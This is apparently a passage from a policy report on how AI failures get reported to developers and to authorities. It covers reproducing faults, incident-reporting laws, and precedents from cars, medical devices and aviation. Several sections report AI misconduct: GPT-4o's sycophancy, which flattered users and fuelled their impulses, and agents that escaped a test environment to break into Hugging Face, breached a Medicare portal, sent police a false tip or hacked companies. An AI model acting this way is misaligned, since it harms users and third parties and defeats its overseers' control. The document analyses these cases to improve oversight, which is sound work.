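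Next, the engineer tries to reproduce the failure. At an error rate of 0.5%, someone who drafts 20 letters from randomly chosen claims has a 90% chance of seeing no false exclusion. Rerunning the drafts in the report is far more efficient, but even that can mislead, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time. If one of the 60 inputs produces the error in one run out of ten, five runs of that input will all look fine 59% of the time. With 30 runs, that chance falls to about 4%.

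A developer's failure to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the customer is wrong. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither the company's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Anthropic eventually found three causes. It had lowered the default amount of thinking the model did before answering. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. A new instruction to keep answers short made the model write worse code.

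InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that people described such different symptoms because each change affected different users at different times. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm its cause. The company thanked users who had sent specific, reproducible examples. Similarly, three infrastructure bugs the summer before had at first looked like ordinary variation in Claude's performance (InfoQ, 2025). A developer should sort scattered complaints by date, product and version before dismissing them as noise.

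### Finding the cause

A false exclusion could come from the model, the instructions, the software that connects the assistant to the insurer's files, or the files themselves. The engineer can separate these causes by checking what went into the draft and then changing one thing at a time.

| Record | What the engineer checks | Likely cause if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text the assistant received | Does it contain the exclusion? | The insurer's files include an outdated policy |
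| Policy number and log of retrieved documents | Did the assistant get the wrong policy, or only part of the right one? | The connecting software |
| Instructions, with the date of each change | Does the error become rarer without a particular line? | The instructions |
| Model version and settings | Does another version avoid the error when everything else stays the same? | The model or its settings |
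| Original draft and posted letter | Does the exclusion appear only in the posted letter? | A template or an employee |

Suppose eight of the 60 drafts relied on an old policy that did exclude slow leaks, which the insurer's staff had forgotten to remove. For the other 52, the assistant had the correct text. The engineer runs each of those 52 inputs 20 times, and the false exclusion appears in 130 of the 1,040 runs. The insurer instructs the assistant to "mention any exclusion that might apply". Without that line, the exclusion appears in only four runs.

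The insurer alone caused eight of the errors. The other 52 came from a badly worded instruction combined with a model that sometimes makes things up, and either company could reduce them. Anthropic used the same method on Claude Code. Its first tests of the instruction to keep answers short had found no problem, but when engineers removed lines from the instructions and ran broader tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance.

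It can be harder to tell whether a problem comes from the model or the partner's product when two companies each hold half of the records. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, offered it to customers. Users complained in *GPT 5 is really bad (at least in Cursor)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that the model was slow and ignored instructions. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI soon said it had doubled the model's speed inside Cursor, partly through better caching. At least some of the slowness therefore came from how the companies ran the model, but the speed improvement doesn't explain the complaints about ignored instructions.

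A partner can't do most of this work alone, so the contract lets it report a failure without knowing the cause. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that outsiders could know whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a flaw. The developer should tell customers in advance that finding the cause is its job, and that it won't bill them if their own files caused the failure. Otherwise the insurer has a reason to investigate for months before reporting a failure.

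The developer also has an interest in blaming the customer's files, so it should send the insurer its test results along with its conclusion. The insurer can then repeat a few of the tests.

### Fixing the fault and warning others

The developer can often limit the damage before it understands the cause. For the insurer, it could add a check that blocks any exclusion whose wording doesn't appear in the customer's policy. Engineers should test the permanent fix on the 60 reported cases and on several hundred other claims, because a change that removes false exclusions may also remove real ones.

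Sometimes the developer will refuse to change a behaviour because it is deliberate. Anthropic had intentionally reduced Claude Code's thinking because long pauses made the program look frozen and used up customers' allowances. When users complained, the company first made the setting easier to find. Most users kept the default, the complaints continued, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, about five weeks after making it. A written refusal should give the reason and describe what new evidence would reopen the case.

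The developer then has to warn other customers in enough detail for them to check their own work. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems gives the dates of each fault, the affected models and the release that fixed the last fault. It also states that the faults did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, so customers that used only the API could quickly tell that they were unaffected.

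A public status page can carry the first warning of faults that affect many users. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log of the previous year's bugs, records that the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September. Anthropic published a technical explanation within the next five days. But a notice about "degraded quality" wouldn't prompt another insurer to look for false exclusions, so the developer should write to such customers directly.

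The final reply to the insurer should also identify which letters the insurer needs to recheck, because a fix won't correct letters already sent. If someone added the faulty instruction on 1 March, the insurer can search every letter since then for exclusions that don't match the policy.

### FLARE-AI's single report

So far the insurer has sent its report to one company, which must forward it if another company built the model. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, but the contract doesn't require anyone to tell those developers. FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built after their comparison, lets a person send one report to several recipients.

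This could help because the twelve existing systems in the comparison cover different kinds of flaw, classify them differently and ask for different information. Eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations, and nine offer a route to public disclosure. Only three accept anonymous reports, so an employee who fears being identified could decide not to report.

FLARE-AI starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system stops reports of such material there and directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. For all other reports, the answers determine which fields appear. Six fields are required, and a long report can have up to 30. People can choose "unknown" if they lack information, and contact details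 are optional.

The person can then download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security bodies and incident databases. The software suggests recipients based on the affected system and sends the report through their APIs or official email addresses. It doesn't store reports centrally. Each report is also in a machine-readable format, so a recipient can load it into its own tracking system.

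The design grew out of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by many of the same researchers for handling flaws that outsiders find. Under the proposal, researchers would use standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise a safe harbour to people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it affects. FLARE-AI supplies a standard report and some of the infrastructure, but protection from being sued by a developer has to come from that developer or the law.

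The researchers consulted experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, which is encouraging. But the software can email developers that haven't agreed to anything, so a long list of possible recipients doesn't mean that those developers have adopted it.

There is no evidence yet that the FLARE-AI form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the form. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates to future studies. A useful study would give the form to some customers and not to others, then use audits to compare the share of failures each group reports.

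Deployment partners have a further reason for caution, because the organisations consulted included no hospital, bank or insurer. The researchers also list faults that pass from a model into products built on it as future work, and the insurer's false exclusions may be that kind of fault. For now, the insurer should use the contact in its contract and treat FLARE-AI as a convenient way to tell others.

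### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

The right people at a developer can receive a report on time and still set it aside because other evidence looks better. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

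Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and had its own experts talk to the model at length. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results and released the update.

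By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It later said the release was "the wrong call".

None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Vague unease about a model is also common. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are a normal part of development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. If OpenAI stopped every release that felt slightly off to somebody, it might release very little.

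But the numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. People often approve of flattery, so a model that had learned to flatter was likely to do well in the A/B test. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but wouldn't have corrected the bias.

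OpenAI could have asked the uneasy experts for a few conversations that bothered them, run the same prompts through the old version, and had people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. That might have taken a couple of days. After the incident, the company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to publish known limitations with each update.

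These experts were OpenAI employees who could speak to the people deciding on the release. An outside partner with the same vague impression would probably have had even less influence.

### The GPT-5 that testers praised

The early reactions to GPT-5 were too favourable. A couple of weeks before the release in August 2025, OpenAI invited five software developers to its headquarters. One of them, Simon Willison, says he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video waiver. OpenAI paid the five to try the new models for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them, and the video appeared online. OpenAI's launch page also cited early testers' praise for how the model handled spacing and typography.

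Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that after the release, ordinary users posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in maths and geography, and many wanted the older models back. Theo Browne, one of the five, had praised GPT-5, and people now accused him of being a shill. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, Browne replied in a video that the released GPT-5 was not the one he had tested.

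He could have been right even if OpenAI had not changed the model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, explains that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was a group of models. A router, software that judges how hard each question is, chose which one answered. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the router had been down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

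Even a working router could give two people very different impressions of GPT-5. Ethan Mollick, a professor with early access, warned that a user who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got one of the best models available and sometimes one of the worst. Willison quotes the warning and Mollick's evidence that, on one independent ranking, GPT-5 came first at its highest thinking setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. According to thezvi, Ben Hylak, another of the five filmed developers, wrote that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was not the same as GPT-5 in the API.

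The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Browne's claim, that many users got something different from what testers had seen. It doesn't establish that OpenAI altered the underlying model between testing and release. Birchtree suggests another explanation, that being part of the launch made Browne more enthusiastic than he realised. Both could be true. A record of the exact model and settings in each test would have let Browne check by repeating a few prompts after the release.

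The choice of testers also limited what they could find. Software developers are well placed to judge coding, which seems to have been GPT-5's greatest strength, but they were less likely to discover that many people would miss GPT-4o's warmer manner. Taking part in the publicity did not silence all of them, and within days Hylak publicly called ChatGPT "really bad right now".

### Designing an early-access programme

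Developers can avoid several of these problems by changing how they run early access. The four measures below follow from the two cases, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

**The people who collect testers' complaints should not also collect their testimonials.** In OpenAI's filmed preview, testers formed their first impressions on camera. A developer could instead ask for a private written report first and let the marketing team approach testers only after the release. The marketing team still needs to know which claims would be false, so the testing team can give it a list of claims to avoid, such as "it never invents exclusions", without revealing who found the problem. This would also partly answer the complaint by Sora's testers that their programme mainly served publicity.

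**The developer should record a decision on every warning before release.** Each entry should contain the tester's words, any examples, the follow-up test, the decision and the name of the person who made it. The developer might stop the release, delay it, publish the problem as a known limitation, or go ahead because the warning seems mistaken. A good A/B test result should count as a reason to go ahead only if the test could have detected the problem. The tester should get a copy of the decision. OpenAI's promised changes would give testers' impressions more weight, but they don't include telling testers what the company decided.

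To keep the work manageable, the developer can combine similar warnings and spend only an hour or two on the vaguest ones. It should also review the warnings it rejected after a few months. If most of them proved correct, it is rejecting too many.

**Developers should tell testers which version they have.** Each test session should show the model version, the thinking setting, the product and, where there is a router, the model that answered. Two days after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI let ordinary users check which model had handled a prompt. Testers should also save 20 or 30 prompts and run them again on release day. If the answers are clearly worse, they can tell the developer before they recommend the product to anyone.

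Employees need the same information. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also said it would test every change to the program's standing instructions on each model and gradually release changes that might reduce quality. A gradual release gives partners time to report a fault while it affects 5% of users instead of all of them.

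**The developer should choose some testers who gain nothing from praise.** It could pick them at random from customers who volunteer, pay them a fixed fee, and promise not to use their names in advertising. Their access should last for a set period whatever they report. The developer will still want some experts and prominent partners, who may find faults that others miss. If the prominent partners are much more positive than the randomly chosen customers, the developer should investigate before quoting the prominent partners.

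These testers also need enough time. If five people try 20 tasks each, there is a 61% chance that a fault affecting 0.5% of tasks never appears. They would need to try about 600 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the insurer's assistant drafts that many letters in less than half a day. Even if the fault appeared, somebody would still have to notice that the exclusion was false.

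## Reporting to public authorities

The new contract requires the insurer to tell the developer about false exclusions, but the law determines whether either company must tell a public authority. As of December 2026, laws written for AI mostly require reports from developers of the largest models, and only after severe harm. A company that uses someone else's system has few such duties, and the main one doesn't apply until December 2027.

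### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. Like most deployment partners, the insurer is a deployer.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | **Deployers** of high-risk systems | Serious incidents; risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | The developer first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately for incidents; "without undue delay" for risks | From December 2027 for most systems |
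| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | From December 2027 for most systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
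| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal key practices | Nobody, because they are voluntary | Incidents and near misses in which AI agents exceed their instructions | Federal agencies | No binding deadline | Published October 2026 |

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, is the only binding rule in the table that covers deployers. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer that can't reach the developer must take over the developer's reporting duties under Article 73.

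The article also covers some near misses. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the developer and the authority and stop using the system. A hospital might therefore have to report a dangerous fault before anyone is injured.

The developer's 15 days to report can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits ten days may leave the developer only five. The first report is allowed to be incomplete. Deployers and developers that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the EU has postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so few partners need to report under Article 26(5) yet.

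Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, sets no fixed deadline for reporting. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A bank or hospital that only uses such a model has no duty under this article.

**The state laws.** As CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A critical safety incident must involve one of the following:

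- someone's unauthorised access to the model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

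The 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a partner may report one but doesn't have to.

The governor signed New York's version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Late amendments brought some of its definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), both states allow only 72 hours to report an incident but define the term essentially as California does.

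New York's governor also agreed with legislators that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company has modified. The approval message is in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This allowance is fair to developers, but the company that modified the model may know exactly what happened, and the Act doesn't require it to supply the missing information.

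### The federal arrangements of autumn 2026

No single federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour in general. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists older laws that may apply. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and health and finance have their own federal rules. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors within four business days. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no data breach or other harm, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

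Since September the White House has tried to fill this gap without legislation. Developers signed a nonbinding accord, and a presidential task force warned them in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The task force gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. By 12 November Michael was describing progress on national reporting standards, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). In December the task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions an end-of-month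 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors.

The most detailed federal text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the federal standards body, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) The document defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The practices mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they "may also apply to deployers".

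That threshold is much lower than California's, and it includes near misses. But it is also narrower in a way that matters to most partners. It covers only agents that exceed their instructions, so an assistant that does its assigned task badly has not caused a control incident.

The Department of Justice (2026) addressed deployers more clearly in guidance it announced on 3 December, which prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department expects companies to detect problems quickly and fix them, but that the department says it won't act as a "general regulator". The guidance creates no new legal regime, but a partner under investigation will probably benefit from having a dated record of the failures it found and corrected.

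The division of work between developers and partners remains unsettled. NIST held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, and its report lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after that announcement.

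California officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The agents had escaped their developer's control, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in California, New York or Illinois.

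OpenAI reported the event to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report it at all. The intrusion killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and the European Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches isn't binding.

A shorter deadline would not have helped with the first delay. No deadline for developers in the table starts before a company knows about an incident, and OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. Other measures might have helped. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. If Hugging Face could have identified the agents from its logs, it could have called OpenAI the same day. The federal practices recommend monitoring agents for unexpected activity and giving outsiders a channel to report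 incidents, but the agencies published them three months after the break-in.

Once OpenAI knew, the code of practice's five-day limit was the most useful rule available. Under it, OpenAI would have reported to the AI Office but not necessarily given other developers an explanation. GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. OpenAI chose to publish a technical report and let in an outside investigator.

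### The breach of the Medicare portal

The dates of the Australian case can be used to calculate how much time each rule would have saved. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after its agent breached the portal. OpenAI had spent up to 54 of those days detecting and documenting the breach.

Suppose a legal deadline had started on 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach:

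| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

None of the American laws would have shortened this delay. The RAISE Act wasn't in force, and the breach doesn't appear to fit California's definition of a critical safety incident. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California. The agency in Canberra needed a rule requiring OpenAI to notify any organisation its agent harmed. The federal practices include coordinating with affected parties, but only voluntarily.

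OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Rules like Article 73, which allow an incomplete first report, remove that reason for waiting.

A deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the first 54 days, which were about two-thirds of the delay. Other cases have the same pattern. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. To shorten such delays, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep good logs, and allow inspectors to check that they do.

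The state laws bind only developers, so they may not cover outside testers either. Fischer and Presta recount that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked for comment. The laboratory may have known before Google did.

### The insurer's letters under each rule

Of the insurer's 200 bad letters a month, 50 are incidents and 150 are near misses. All of them concern damage to homes.

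| Rule | Letters to report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 26(5) and 73 | None | Drafting letters about home insurance claims is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably none | It binds the model's developer, and a lost claim of $2,000 is unlikely to count as serious harm |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | They bind developers, and nobody died or suffered an injury |
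| Federal key practices | None | They are voluntary, and the assistant did not exceed its instructions |
| Data-protection laws | None, unless a letter exposes personal data | A false statement about cover is not a data breach |

The AI Act's list includes systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An insurer that used AI for those tasks would come under Article 26(5) in December 2027, but the article might still not cover its claims letters.

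Suppose two of the 200 letters also contain another customer's medical details. Under the EU's data-protection law, the insurer would generally have to report those two to the authority within 72 hours. It would have no similar duty to report the other 198, even though some of them cost a family $2,000.

Insurance law fills part of the gap. In most American states, an insurer commits an unfair claims practice if it misrepresents what a policy covers, either knowingly or often enough to be a general business practice. An insurer whose audits keep finding false exclusions will struggle to claim that it didn't know. The insurance supervisor can examine its files and order it to pay. But these laws generally don't require the insurer to report each case, so the supervisor first needs a complaint or another reason to look.

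### Crash reports and the Tesla inquiry

The car industry has a wider duty to report. Since 2021, the road-safety regulator NHTSA has had a standing order requiring named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on shortly before impact. They don't have to decide whether the system caused the crash. In about the first ten months, companies reported nearly 400 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving.

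Tesla accounted for 273 of the driver-assistance crashes. Its cars send data back to the company, so it learns of crashes that other manufacturers may never hear about. The time limit for reporting a crash starts when a company receives notice of it, so a manufacturer with worse information can report fewer crashes and still obey the order. Buyers therefore can't use the raw counts to judge whose system is safest.

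Tesla had good data but still did not report crashes promptly. On 10 October 2025, NHTSA (2025) wrote to the company about an inquiry into reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. Some of these reports were due within one day of Tesla receiving notice of the crash, and others within five days. An attachment to the letter lists more than 100 reports that may have been late.

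NHTSA asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash, which employees had discovered it, and whether computer outages or faulty communication modules in the cars had caused the delay. Tesla already knew that some data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had begun to search its older data. The regulator also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which it knew about from a newspaper. NHTSA did not conclude in the letter that Tesla broke the order. If Tesla does not answer the letter fully, it could have to pay $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million.

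NHTSA has penalised incomplete reports. In 2024 the self-driving company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after its reports omitted that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

The inquiry suggests that an AI reporting rule should require three dates: when the failure happened, when somebody first noticed it, and when the company reported it. With only the last date, a regulator can't tell a prompt report from one that sat in a database for months.

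If a similar rule applied, the insurer would have to report all 50 letters that caused someone to lose a valid claim, without first working out whether the model or an old policy document was the source of the error.

### Device reports from hospitals

Medical devices offer the closest precedent for deployment partners, because the hospitals that use them have a duty to report. Under American rules, a hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a death must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury within the same period, but only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer then normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection.

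Manufacturers must report a near miss to the FDA when the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but reporting is voluntary for hospitals. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year in total.

The rules for hospitals exist because voluntary reporting failed. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. In 1990 Congress passed a law requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

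The reporting duty helped less than Congress hoped. After several outbreaks and injuries linked to devices, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and announced in 2016 that some had not sent required reports. Staff often did not know the rules or had not been trained in them. The agency doubted that these hospitals were unusual, and said most of them needed no further action because they were willing to correct the problems. The law allows fines of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation, but these do little to deter a hospital that does not expect to be penalized.

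The 17 hospitals were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of under-reporting. But the evidence makes it unlikely that Article 26(5) will produce full reports from AI deployers just by coming into force. A nurse or claims handler has to know that the duty exists and recognise that it covers the failure.

### The dispute over thresholds

Many critics consider the current thresholds for reporting AI incidents too high. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the problems. Its main evidence is that the public learned about recent breakouts from researchers, victims, government evaluators and developers' announcements, even though reporting laws already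 existed.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for future policy. It can't do that if almost nothing qualifies for a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report may contain very little.

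Developers and their trade groups objected that the state laws were too demanding. Stateline quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and its reporting requirements vague. The complaint about burden seems weak for the law as passed, since a developer has to report a critical safety incident only if one occurs. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

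Companies also dislike having to follow a different definition in each state. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes this argument, citing the separate cost thresholds in New York's earlier bill. The final New York law is closer to California's. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the state rules on incident reporting. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill has an exception for deployers, so states could presumably still write rules for companies that use AI.

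The strongest argument against a very low reporting threshold is the number of reports it would produce. If 1,000 companies each had 200 bad drafts a month and had to report every one, authorities would receive 2.4 million reports a year, roughly as many as the FDA receives for all medical devices. If the companies had to report only the drafts that harmed someone, the total would be 600,000. If each company combined similar drafts into one monthly report, it would be 12,000. An authority can therefore include near misses without receiving too many reports to handle, provided it asks companies to report patterns, with a count and a few examples.

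### Mandatory, voluntary and hybrid reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that shaped SB 53, favours requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily. It argues that users see harms that developers miss, but that requiring every user to report would be hard to enforce.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose a reporting system with three parts. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, they and their employees could report others voluntarily, and journalists, watchdogs and the public could report through a separate channel. The proposal, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on health care, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. Transport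 was better at finding causes because independent boards investigate accidents, and Dixon and Frase want a similar board for AI.

California's hybrid leaves reporting by deployment partners voluntary, so it depends on the same incentives that kept the insurer quiet. Dixon and Frase's hybrid would require reports from "relevant AI actors", a group that can include companies using AI. That seems better, because a hospital may be the only organisation that knows an AI system harmed a patient. The evidence from medical devices suggests that even mandatory reporting needs to be backed by training and inspections.

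A reasonable duty for partners might copy the device rules. Partners would report deaths and serious injuries to an authority and the developer within a few days, and patterns of smaller harm to the developer within a month. The developer would tell the authority about any pattern that affected several customers. The insurer would therefore report the false exclusions only to the developer, which would tell the authority if two or three insurers reported them.

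### Candour and liability

Hoefer points out that a company's account of what failed and what its engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps the next safety team. Companies therefore have a reason to report late and vaguely, even when the law requires a report.

GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect people who report in good faith. The White House task force has discussed similar protections to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. But a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expires in December 2026. Constantin (2026) warns in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that without it, lawyers would be able to block such sharing.

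The device rules are a useful model because they generally keep a hospital's report from being used as evidence in a private lawsuit, unless the hospital knew that the report contained false information. Patients can still sue and prove their case with medical records and witnesses. A similar rule for AI would stop a policyholder's lawyer from using the insurer's report in court, but the lawyer could still use the false letter, the policy and the insurer's refusal to pay.

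## Choosing between confidential sharing and publication

Keeping a report out of court makes it safer to write, but the insurer still has to decide who may read it. If only the developer and a trusted third party see its findings on the false exclusions, the insurer risks little embarrassment, but other insurers with the same assistant may never hear of the fault. If the insurer publishes the findings, everyone can check their own letters and the developer has a strong reason to act, but other partners may see the headlines and decide to report nothing.

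Suppose, using invented numbers, that partners find 100 serious faults a year. We can then compare three arrangements by how many of those faults partners would report and how widely each warning would spread.

| Who can read the report | Faults reported | Share of exposed users who get a warning | Faults × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with the partner's name | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Only a confidential scheme and its members | 60 | 40% | 24 |
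| The scheme sees the name; the public gets an anonymous version | 50 | 85% | 42.5 |

The first two rows could easily swap order. If confidential warnings reached only 25% of exposed users, the second row would fall to 15, and full publication would be better. The third arrangement does best here because users rarely need to know who found a fault in order to check for it. American aviation has used a similar arrangement since 1976.

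### How the aviation scheme works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain and reported this through their company's new internal reporting programme. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. According to *ASRS*, NASA's history of the national reporting system it runs, this failure led to the idea for the system.

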